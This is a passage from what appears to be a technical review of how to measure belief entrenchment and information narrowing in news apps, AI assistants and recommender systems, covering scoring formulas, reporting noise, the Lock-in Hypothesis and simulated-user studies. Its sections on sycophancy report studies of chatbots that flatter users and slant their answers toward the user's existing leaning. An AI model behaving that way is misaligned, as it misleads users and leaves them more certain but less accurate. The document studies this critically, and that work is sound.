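Someone who ignores the auditor completely gets a better score than someone who gives the prediction half its proper weight. If the average score falls toward zero after a company changes its assistant, users may have become more responsive to evidence, or they may have stopped responding to it altogether. For example, the rail sceptic would pass this test despite staying at 0.8 all year and then ignoring solid counter-evidence.

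The analyst can't tell these cases apart from beliefs alone, but exposure logs can record whether the app showed the reader relevant evidence. If it did and the reader's belief stayed the same, the reader may have become unresponsive, whereas if it didn't, the problem may be narrowing. Logs can't measure how strong the evidence was, so it's better to also give a random sample of readers evidence of known strength and use the log-odds regression.

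Outcomes also help, because once the truth about a claim is known, the analyst can add it to the record as a final belief of 0 or 1. If someone stays at 0.90 on ten claims and only five turn out to be true, the final step adds an average movement of 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.41, while uncertainty falls by only 0.09. The person now clearly fails the test because there is too much movement. An analyst who looked only at the sign of the difference would describe a stubborn person as over-reacting, so analysts should calculate the result both with and without the final step.

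Even this doesn't catch everyone who fails to update. If someone stays at 0.70 on claims that are true 70% of the time, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.21. This person's forecasts are well calibrated but less accurate than they could be. Their expected Brier score is 0.21, while a Bayesian who listened to the auditor would get 0.14. Comparing the accuracy of people who had access to the same information can therefore reveal people who don't update but whom both tests miss.

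### Errors in reported beliefs

People don't report their beliefs exactly. Someone who thinks a claim has a 0.70 chance of being true might put a slider at 0.62 one day and 0.75 the next. These random errors push the Martingale Score down. If a report is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so the belief seems to have fallen. The reverse happens when a report is too low.

Let V be the variance of people's true beliefs and σ² the variance of their reporting errors. If the errors are independent of one another and of the true beliefs, then in a large sample:

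observed slope = (true slope × V − σ²) / (V + σ²)

With a belief variance of 0.04, an error variance of 0.01 and a true slope of 0.10, the observed slope is (0.004 − 0.01)/0.05, or −0.12, so entrenched people appear to over-react. An error variance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points, which is plausible for a quick survey. Even errors of about six points would reduce the observed slope to zero and completely hide the entrenchment.

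The same errors add 2σ² to movement at every step, or 0.02 in this example, so they make people appear to overreact on both tests. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that errors could explain the excess movement in their human forecasters' reports only if reports near 0.5 were typically off by about 13 points, which they considered implausibly large.

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Call the answers A and B. If their errors are independent, half the variance of the difference between A and B is an estimate of σ². The analyst can also use B as an instrument. The change in belief is calculated from A, and the slope becomes:

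M = Cov(Δb, B) / Cov(A, B)

B's error isn't part of the change, so it no longer creates a spurious negative relationship. In the example, the slope is now 0.004/0.04 = 0.10, which is correct. Averaging repeated answers helps less. With four answers per survey, the error variance falls to 0.0025, but the observed slope is still only about 0.04. Asking twice fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it, because the two errors are the same.

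If the survey asked each question only once but ran for at least three rounds, the analyst can use the belief from the previous round as the instrument, as Akke and colleagues did. They tested this method on a simulated Bayesian with noisy reports. The ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero. The method requires errors to be independent between rounds, so it would still give biased results if, for example, a reader's bad mood affected two surveys in a row.

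They corrected movement by subtracting the noise, which they estimated from the tendency of each change to reverse the one before it. This treats all reversals as noise, including those of someone who really keeps changing their mind. Estimating σ² from repeated questions avoids this problem.

Comparing randomized groups also helps. If the true slope is 0.10 for people who use an assistant and zero for people who don't, the observed slopes in the example are −0.12 and −0.20. Both are too low, but the difference between them is 0.08, only slightly below the true difference of 0.10. This comparison works if the assistant doesn't change how carefully people answer or how widely their beliefs vary.

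None of these corrections deals with systematic errors. Random errors push slopes down, so they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, but a judge that hedges could. Suppose the judge halves every belief in log-odds, so that it records 0.70 as 0.60. When a Bayesian who starts at 0.70 hears the auditor, their recorded belief will rise from 0.60 to 0.63 on average. With an equal number of people who start at 0.30, the slope is 0.26, even though everyone updated correctly.

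A judge that exaggerates has the opposite effect. If it doubles the log-odds, the same Bayesian seems to fall from 0.84 to 0.71. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs their judge recorded were overconfident but couldn't tell whether the judge or the models caused the overconfidence, so some of the over-reaction they measured may have come from the judge.

People can hedge or exaggerate in surveys too. The best check is to include claims whose truth will soon be known. If claims that people rate at 0.60 turn out true 70% of the time, the analyst should correct the scale before running either test.

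## Measuring narrowing in conversations with AI assistants

An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so it has no catalog of articles or list of the ones shown to each reader, as a news app does. Exposure therefore consists of the claims, sources and viewpoints in its answers, which depend partly on the user's questions. If the rail sceptic asks why the line will lose money, even a fair assistant will mostly give reasons why it will. An analyst who looks only at the answers can't tell whether the assistant or the user made them one-sided.

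To separate the two, the analyst can ask the same question and change only the opinion stated with it. The analyst asks about the rail line with no opinion, then with "I think it will lose money", then with "I think it will make money". If the answers differ consistently over many repeats, the assistant is adapting them to the user's opinion. To measure narrowing, the analyst asks the same questions every month. If the assistant remembers past conversations, the analyst should ask them with and without the user's history.

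### Counting viewpoints in the answers

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures for a single answer. Let H be the set of viewpoints that people hold or consider defensible, and let M be the set of viewpoints in the answer:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose people hold eight positions on the rail line, and an answer presents four of them plus one that nobody holds. Coverage is 4/8, or 50%, and validity is 4/5, or 80%. If coverage were the only measure, an assistant could score high by listing every position imaginable. The analyst also has to count paraphrases as one position, such as "it costs too much" and "it's too expensive."

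The result depends on who chose the eight positions. The PluralEval benchmark takes its positions from real online discussions, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). If a language model matches answers to positions, people should check a sample of its decisions, especially for viewpoints it may not identify reliably.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing coverage measures don't show what the answers leave out, which matters over many conversations. If each answer covers four of eight positions, average coverage is 50% whether the same four are always missing or the missing ones vary. But users eventually see all eight only if the missing ones vary.

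Coverage counts even a token mention, so it helps to measure balance too, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They listed 201 considerations for and against the choices in 30 decision tasks, then had a language model mark which ones a chatbot raised, with human raters checking a sample. On average, 62% of the considerations that an ordinary chatbot raised supported the choice the user already leaned toward. They also sent the chatbot scripted opening messages that differed in the user's leaning. Its first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include a consideration favoring one side if the message leaned that way, so the users' own questions can't fully explain the imbalance.

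OP-Bench uses 60 questions to test how well answers represent groups of people with different opinions, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark often scores an answer that takes one stance higher than an answer that presents several. An analyst should try any such benchmark on a few obviously balanced and obviously one-sided answers before relying on it.

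### What users ask next

Follow-up questions show whether a user is looking for contrary evidence. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) measures this as the share of a person's queries that favor their existing view minus the share that go against it. Someone who asks three questions looking for support and two looking for objections scores 20%. The analyst should also report the share of queries that seek contrary evidence, because a user who asks only neutral questions and one who asks equally for both sides both score zero.

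Sharma and colleagues asked 115 people in the United States to research a disputed topic, such as universal health care. They randomly assigned each person to a conventional search engine, a GPT-4 assistant, or a GPT-4 assistant that linked to its sources. All three systems used the same balanced collection of documents. Afterward, everyone read two new articles, one on each side.

| | Search engine | Assistant | Assistant with sources |
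|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for minus queries against own view | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude change toward own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Agreement with own side's article minus agreement with the other (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Attitudes barely changed in any group, but the people who had used an assistant favored their own side's article by about twice as much. Each group had only about 40 people. Counting queries also makes the search engine look better than it was, because its users chose which links to open as well, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it.

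In a follow-up, the researchers added 148 people who used an assistant biased toward or against their view. The query score was 43% with the agreeing assistant and 12% with the opposing one. It was 16% with a neutral assistant, but those participants came from the first experiment, so that comparison is weaker. One possible explanation for the high score is that users adapt to the way the assistant talks. The assistant therefore partly shapes the follow-up questions that determine what it shows next.

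An AI assistant can give a broad answer to a narrow question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on how people's search terms limit what they learn. In one, described in PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, some people used a chatbot that answered only what they asked, and others used one that also gave pros and cons. People who got the broader answers changed their beliefs more and found the answers just as useful. Prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches had only a limited effect.

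### The Lock-in Hypothesis

If a developer trains new models on users' conversations, one person's opinions can affect the answers that other people get. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that evidence can hardly change. The paper supports the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

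In the model, N − 1 users and one AI system estimate an unknown number, such as the rail line's eventual profit. In every round, each user makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines the users' beliefs and tells everyone the result, and each user combines that result with their own measurements. The AI gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value.

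The users' mistake is to treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Suppose the AI's confidence rises by one unit. Each of the N − 1 users gains λ₂ units and passes λ₁λ₂ back, so the AI gets back (N−1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold is therefore:

(N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, the repeated confidence fades and everyone's belief converges to the truth. Above it, the repeated confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence by 1.21. After 50 trips, one unit of confidence has grown to more than 13,000, while each user has made only about 100 measurements.

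Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 users both weights only have to exceed 0.1. This assumes that the AI gives each user the same weight regardless of how many users there are. If it averaged the users' beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to treat the AI as more confident than it is. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, and that the model leaves out forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from human data.

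The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the final number will be. If thousands of users make independent errors, their early measurements could average out close to the truth. The group would still be far too certain and would respond too little if the truth later changed.

The simulation used written opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on four topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people treated the authority as an expert and updated their opinions after hearing from it. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 as opposite extremes. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. For example, opinions about the legacy of the judge Ruth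 Bader Ginsburg started in two opposing clusters and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

This is homogenization, since the agents became more like each other. To show that the loop caused it, a researcher would need to compare these runs with others in which the authority ignored the agents' opinions. Language models may also defer to a supposed expert more readily than people do. The simulation didn't test whether the agents would hold on to their final opinions when shown evidence against them, because they never received any evidence. Qiu and colleagues list that test as future work.

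### Concept diversity in real conversations

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They had a language model extract the concepts from each conversation, then grouped similar concepts into a tree of clusters. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is:

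D = 1 − ln(E[|T| / |T_uv|]) / ln|T|

|T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |T_uv| is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both concepts u and v, and E is the average over random pairs of concepts in users' messages. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, D is 1. If the smallest cluster containing each pair has 100 concepts, D is 0.5, and if all the concepts in the messages are identical, D is 0. Unlike topic entropy, this measure treats "income tax" and "sales tax" as more alike than "income tax" and "baptism".

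The measure is very sensitive to repetition because it takes the average before the logarithm. In the same tree, if 99% of pairs were completely unrelated and 1% were identical, D would fall to 0.5. A few people repeatedly asking about one subject could therefore lower the score for everyone. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, which helps with automated messages but not with popular subjects.

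They tested whether diversity fell over the year and whether its trend turned downward when the website switched to a new GPT version. They repeated the tests with five other combinations of measure and data.

| Test | Main measure | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 users | Fell | Mostly fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5-turbo users | Rose | Mixed |
| Switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Turned downward | Broadly similar |
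| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Turned downward | Turned downward |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Turned downward | Unclear, with one upward |
| Effect of version switches on the same heavy users | Negative, not significant (p = 0.07) | All negative, two of five significant |

The increase among GPT-3.5-turbo users is the clearest result against the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues suggest people might have moved specialized tasks from one model to the other, but say this wouldn't explain the large difference in moral, political and religious concepts. In a separate analysis, diversity fell with use among heavy users and rose among light users. Light users who found the answers repetitive may have left.

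The researchers tested for a break by fitting one curve before each switch and another after it, then checking whether the slope changed. They reason that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope probably comes from the new version. But an election, a school holiday or a wave of new users could also change the slope, and there were only three dates to check. Following the same heavy users reduces the problem of new users, but outside events could still have affected them.

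Giving the new version to a random half of the website's users would have ruled out news and holidays as explanations, because both halves would have had the same ones. A difference between the halves would still show only that the new version had an effect, which might come from its style or abilities rather than from training on people's conversations. To test the loop itself, a developer would have to compare two models that differed only in whether they had learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why diversity dropped.

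Concept diversity also measures what users write, not what the assistant shows them or what they believe. They may ask about fewer subjects because they have learned what the assistant is good at.

### Flattering assistants and certainty

Researchers often ask people how certain they are before and after a conversation, particularly when studying sycophancy, assistants' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with chatbots designed to be sycophantic made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

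In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a task with a correct answer. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but someone might guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot then gave more examples, and people updated their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

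| Examples from the chatbot | Change in confidence | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | −20.6 | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 | 29.5% |

The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In the group that saw random numbers, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, more than in any other group. But even if their confidence had not changed, the group's average confidence would have dropped by about 48 points.

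The ordinary chatbot's users probably saw fewer examples that contradicted their guess, which is an effect on exposure. These results don't show that the chatbot made people less responsive to evidence. People who saw random examples lost confidence quickly, so they clearly could respond. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfect Bayesian would become too certain if they mistook examples chosen to fit their guess for random ones. In their model, beliefs averaged across people don't change, so the Martingale Score would be zero even as individuals became more and more certain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a related simulation in which users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of false beliefs much less often.

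More certainty isn't always a bad sign either. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people complete ten tasks each, such as investing money or forecasting a company's earnings. People first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or went straight to their decision, with the order assigned at random. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also raised certainty by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations and, on tasks with a correct answer, accuracy by 0.12. People became more certain while moving away from their first inclination, probably because they had learned something.

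With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Certainty rose more than with the ordinary chatbot, but accuracy seemed to improve less, so certainty is easier to interpret alongside accuracy. The share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did, which makes it the more useful measure of exposure.

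### Whether people still respond to later evidence

An assistant can make someone more certain without making them less responsive to evidence. If a conversation raises the rail-line user's confidence from 0.70 to 0.90, and the auditor's prediction of a profit then lowers it to 0.69, the user has responded exactly as they should.

The experiments on flattering assistants mostly measure people's views right after the conversation, so they can't separate the effect of narrower exposure from that of reduced responsiveness to evidence. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes a little closer, finding that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of people's wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic chatbot. But the chatbots may have given people different information, so the result could come from exposure alone. Longer studies exist, but the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner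 and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, looked at personal relationships rather than responses to evidence.

The best hint so far probably comes from Sharma and colleagues, who showed people two articles after their searches. The articles came from outside the assistant, and people's reactions to them differed between randomized groups. But the researchers asked how much people agreed with each article, not how much it changed their beliefs, and nobody knew how strong the articles' evidence was.

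A small addition to the number task would test responsiveness more directly. After the last round, the researcher could show everyone the sequence 10-4-22, which fits the real rule but contradicts the guess that numbers go up by two. The researcher would then compare how much confidence in that guess changed among people who had made it, using log-odds to allow for their different starting confidence. If the ordinary chatbot's users changed their confidence less than people who had seen no examples from a chatbot, that would be evidence of reduced responsiveness.

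## Testing a system on simulated users whose preferences change

Experiments with people are slow and may harm the participants. Before release, a developer can instead run the system on simulated users, which are programs that choose items from the lists a policy produces and, in some designs, change their preferences as they go. The developer can simulate months of recommendations in a few hours, then test another policy on exactly the same users. But the results depend on how the simulated users behave, and a wrong assumption about their behavior can make the simulation show narrowing that wouldn't happen with real people or miss narrowing that would.

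### How a simulation works

The developer has to:

1. specify how a user chooses from a list
2. specify how the user's preferences change
3. repeat a loop in which the policy recommends items, the users choose, and the developer retrains the policy on their choices
4. run the same users under a baseline policy, such as random recommendations
5. check the simulated users against real ones

The first four steps fit into a small example. Suppose a news app covers only immigration and sport. Let f be immigration's share of a reader's feed, c its share of the reader's clicks, and u the reader's preference for immigration over sport. The choice rule is:

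c / (1 − c) = e^u × f / (1 − f)

With u = 0.2 and an evenly split feed, the reader clicks on immigration 55% of the time. The developer then retrains the app so that the next feed has the same mix as the clicks, and the reader's preference changes:

u_next = u + k × (2c − 1)

The term 2c − 1 is immigration's share of the clicks minus sport's. Reading about a topic increases the reader's interest in it if k is 0.1 and reduces that interest if k is −0.1. If k is 0, preferences don't change. The table shows the result of ten rounds.

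| Rule for preferences | Immigration's share of the feed | Final u | Final u if the feed stays evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 88% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reading builds interest | 98% | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Reading causes boredom | 68% | −0.13 | 0.12 |

In the frozen row, the reader's slight preference for immigration never changes, but the feed still ends up 88% immigration. Each retraining adds the preference to the feed, and the reader's next clicks add it again. The rule for how preferences change determines whether the final share is 68% or 98%, and whether the reader ends up preferring immigration or sport.

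The last column is the baseline. When reading builds interest, u rises from 0.20 to 0.33 even with an evenly split feed, so the personalized feed accounts for 0.44 of the total increase of 0.57.

### Rules written by hand

Early simulations used rules much like these. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, showed a simulated user five items at a time. The user's interest in an item, μ, determined the probability of a click, p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raised μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowered it by δ, so:

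expected change in μ = δ × (2p − 1)

With δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, the click probability is 0.62 and the expected change is 0.0024. Interest therefore tends to move further from zero, whether it starts above or below. Under this rule, even random recommendations eventually push interests to extremes, though slowly. The simulation can't provide evidence that recommenders make people's interests extreme, because the researchers assumed a rule under which that happens anyway.

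The sign of δ matters as much as the sign of k did for the news app. Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, which pulls μ back toward zero. Interest seems to go to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, although Jiang and colleagues say it does so for every item.

Over 5,000 steps, simulated users' interests moved away from their starting points most slowly when recommendations were random. They moved faster under two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while still trying other items, and faster still under a policy that knew each user's exact interests. Under the simulation's rule for how interests change, a more accurate recommender therefore changes users' interests faster. But Jiang and colleagues measured only the distance from the initial interests, so a user who developed a strong interest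 in 50 new subjects would also have scored high.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences stayed fixed. In each round, every user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was in the list. An item in tenth place had to seem about six times as good as the item in first place to be chosen over it. The researchers paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender and measured the overlap between the items the two had consumed. They then subtracted the same pair's overlap under an ideal recommender with perfect information about what everyone would like.

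When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, the extra overlap in what users consumed was small and soon disappeared. When they retrained the recommenders every round, all except the random one made users' consumption more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they consumed. The users' preferences never changed, so growing similarity in what simulated users consume doesn't show that their tastes are converging.

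*T-RECS* (2021) introduces a toolkit for such simulations and rebuilds this one, with 400 trials for each recommender. The results showed a similar pattern, but the toolkit's developers had to guess at details that the original paper leaves unclear. For example, Chaney and colleagues write that each simulation ran for 1,000 time intervals, but the procedure they describe adds up to 100. The developers ruled out many possible versions and chose the one whose results looked most like the original, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

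They also extended the simulation with creators who made more of whatever people had clicked on. Each creator's output became narrower under every recommender, including the random one. As in Jiang and colleagues' work, the rule for how the creators changed made some narrowing likely under any recommender.

### Learning how preferences change from logs

A developer with records of real users can try to learn the rule for preference change instead of inventing it. Carroll and colleagues propose a way to do this, though they still assume a rule for choices. Here x is an item, s is the list the user sees, and u is now a set of numbers describing the user's preferences:

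P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in s) × e^(β × match between x and u)

A higher β means the user more consistently picks the items that best match their preferences. A neural network uses a user's past lists and choices to estimate their current preferences as a probability distribution. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices in the logs. To predict well late in a history, the network has to learn how earlier recommendations tend to change preferences.

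The developer can then test a new policy:

1. Estimate a user's preferences from their real history.
2. Have the new policy produce a list.
3. Use the choice rule to draw a simulated choice from the list.
4. Add the list and the choice to the history as if they were real, then estimate the preferences again.
5. Repeat for as many steps as needed, run the whole process many times, and average the results.

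Running the same steps with random recommendations gives the baseline. To compare the new policy with this baseline, Carroll and colleagues ask how much a user would have valued the items chosen under the new policy if that user had had other preferences. The table shows their results for a policy trained for immediate engagement and one trained for long-term engagement.

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement |
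|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

An engagement measure would favor the long-term policy because it uses only the first row. But if users had the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, they would have given a negative value to what that policy led them to choose.

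The researchers tested the method only on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. They trained the network on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories, each containing ten choices made under a mixture of recommendation policies. The network estimated users' next preferences almost as accurately as a method given the true rules. It also roughly reproduced how preferences would drift under random recommendations, a policy for which it had no training data.

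The learned model was much less accurate about the size of the long-term policy's effect. The figures in the table come from the simulation's true rules. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model instead, the −1.09 became 2.05, so a developer relying on it would have missed that users' other selves would have disliked the items. The researchers emphasize that the estimates ranked the policies correctly, which is mostly true for the sum of the three measures. Among four policies, two of them trained with a penalty on preference change, only the top two swapped places, and their true scores were close.

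The experiment also doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate people. The researchers made their simulated users easier to predict, and therefore easier to engage, when they had certain preferences. As a result, the long-term policy could increase engagement by pushing users toward those preferences.

A harder problem with real logs is that the assumed choice rule may be wrong. Suppose the news app puts immigration and sport at the top of the feed equally often in January, and a reader's clicks are split evenly between them. In June the app always puts immigration at the top, which doubles the odds that the reader clicks on it rather than sport, so its share of the clicks rises to 67%. If the choice rule ignores position, the reader's estimated preference for immigration rises from 0 to 0.69, even though their actual preference hasn't changed.

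Holding back some of June's choices to test the model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong rule correctly predicts 67% for those too. To detect it, the app would have to swap the positions at random for some readers. In Carroll and colleagues' own test, a wrong choice rule did make predictions of held-out choices worse, but their logs came from several policies. Logs from just one would provide fewer chances to catch the error.

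### Language models as simulated users

Many newer simulations avoid equations by having a language model play each user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* describes a large example called RecLoop. In it, the language model Qwen3-8B played 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys, based on real Amazon customers. Each simulated buyer, or agent, had three components:

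- The *profile* was a description of the customer's interests and habits that a language model wrote from their past purchases and reviews.
- The *memory* held the agent's choices over the last five cycles and its reasons for them.
- In *periodic reflection*, every five cycles, the model reviewed the agent's whole history and updated the profile, keeping the original as an anchor.

In each of 15 cycles, a recommender showed every agent five products and the agent picked one. The researchers then added the choices to the training data and retrained the recommender. They tested two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score every product. They also tested two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which generate a short series of codes identifying a product, starting with the broadest distinctions. The table gives the overlap between different agents' lists in the last cycle,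 and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the recommender spread its toy recommendations across the catalog.

| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first cycle | Gini, toys, last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

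Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. With SASRec, the average pair of office buyers therefore shared nearly two products.

The researchers conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow individual lists less than conventional ones do and make users less alike. The results for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. For toys, OneRec, a generative recommender, ended with the most overlap between users of the four systems, and Mamba4Rec, a conventional one, spread its recommendations most evenly.

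Category entropy fell over the 15 cycles in every case except OneRec's toy recommendations across the 191 finest categories, mentioned earlier. In that case, entropy was 1.49 to 1.57 times its first-cycle level in every cycle after the first, so almost all of the increase must have come with the first retraining.

OneRec's first lists must also have been quite narrow. A list of five products can have at most five effective categories, so if entropy later reached 1.57 times its starting level, the first lists had at most 5^(1/1.57), or about 2.8, effective categories. The rise may reflect recovery from a poor start more than the loop broadening what people saw. Studies that report diversity relative to the first cycle should also give the starting value.

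RecLoop also measured narrowing inside the generative recommenders. For TIGER's office recommendations, the entropy of the first code, which is the broadest, fell by 54% over the 15 cycles, while the entropy of the last code fell by only 13%. The ten most common first codes rose from 27% to 87% of recommendations. TIGER was sending most users to a few broad parts of the catalog while still varying the products within them. The codes don't necessarily match the shop's own categories, so a developer could see this kind of narrowing before category entropy falls. A larger model kept more codes in use. After 15 cycles of toy recommendations, the largest version of OneRec still used 233 of the 256 codes at the finest level, while the smallest used 70.

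The researchers acknowledge that they ran each setup only once and didn't calibrate the agents against real customers' behavior. They also didn't include a random recommender or a run with frozen preferences, so we can't tell how much of the narrowing came from the agents' changing profiles.

### Bubble Escape Potential

A fall in diversity could come from the recommender or from users who don't want anything else. To separate the two, Feng and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-14B play the same 200 users in two runs, with opposite instructions. In one run, the users actively tried items outside their tastes. In the other, they relied on whatever the system recommended. Both runs lasted eight rounds, with retraining after each round.

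Let D be the number of different categories in an exploring user's recommendations in one round, and D′ the number for the same user when passive. The Bubble Escape Potential for round t is:

BEP_t = Σ D / Σ D′

The sums cover all users, and the final score is the average over all rounds. A score of 1.5 means that exploring users saw 50% more categories than passive ones. Feng and colleagues interpret a lower score as a sign of a more severe filter bubble, because exploring does less to widen what users see.

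On film data, a random recommender scored 1.35 and TiCoSeRec, one of the more accurate recommenders tested, scored 1.24. With milder instructions to the simulated users, the scores fell to 1.20 and 1.05, respectively. The score therefore depends on how the researcher words the instructions, so scores are comparable only when the instructions are the same.

The random recommender's score is suspicious because its recommendations shouldn't depend on what users do. Exploring and passive users should see about the same number of categories, which would give a score of 1. A likely explanation is that the exploring users looked at more pages. Feng and colleagues set exploring users' activity to the highest level and passive users' to the lowest, and the system showed recommendations one page at a time. The measure counts categories without adjusting for the number of items each user saw.

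As with light and heavy news readers, seeing more items means seeing more categories. If there are 20 equally common categories, someone who sees 20 random items will see 12.8 categories on average, and someone who sees 40 items will see 17.4. The second person sees 1.36 times as many categories, even though the recommender treats both people identically. Feng and colleagues don't give the list lengths, so this remains a guess, but anyone using the measure should count categories in the same number of items for every user.

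Keeping the lists at a fixed length would expose another problem. A random recommender would then score about 1, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a severe bubble, even though its users see everything. The table shows three imaginary recommenders.

| Recommender | Categories, exploring users | Categories, passive users | BEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 |

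C gets the best score, but A shows everyone at least twice as many categories as C. A and B get the same score despite being opposites. The ratio is useful for measuring how much a user's behavior changes what the system shows, but it has to be reported with the two counts it comes from.

The counts might also explain why the score fell when the researchers replaced some recommendations with random items. It was lowest at about 30% random items and returned to its original level at around 70%. The researchers suggest that a little randomness may reinforce personalization, but the score can also fall when both groups see more variety. For example, if exploring users see 12 categories and passive users see 8, the score is 1.5. If random items add two categories for everyone, the score falls to 14/10, or 1.4. Without the separate counts, a lower score is weak evidence against mixing in random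 items.

To check that their simulated users were realistic, Feng and colleagues tested whether the simulated users would pick the items that the real users had picked. Their choices matched the real ones 68% of the time. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that real users had picked about half of the test items, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The simulated users also rated films too generously. They gave four or five stars 78% of the time, compared with 58% for real users, and almost never gave one star.

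### How closely language models imitate people who change

Simulated users can match people's single choices more easily than they can match how people change. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, as an unsolved problem. It attributes this to language models being poor at modeling sequences of events.

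Several studies suggest that language models change their opinions too easily. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models' belief changes correlated only weakly with those of individual people, and that the models conformed more to others' opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated language models. The people's opinions barely changed, while the models' opinions moved 1.2 points toward the other side on a five-point scale. This evidence is less direct because the models were debating partners, not stand-ins for particular people.

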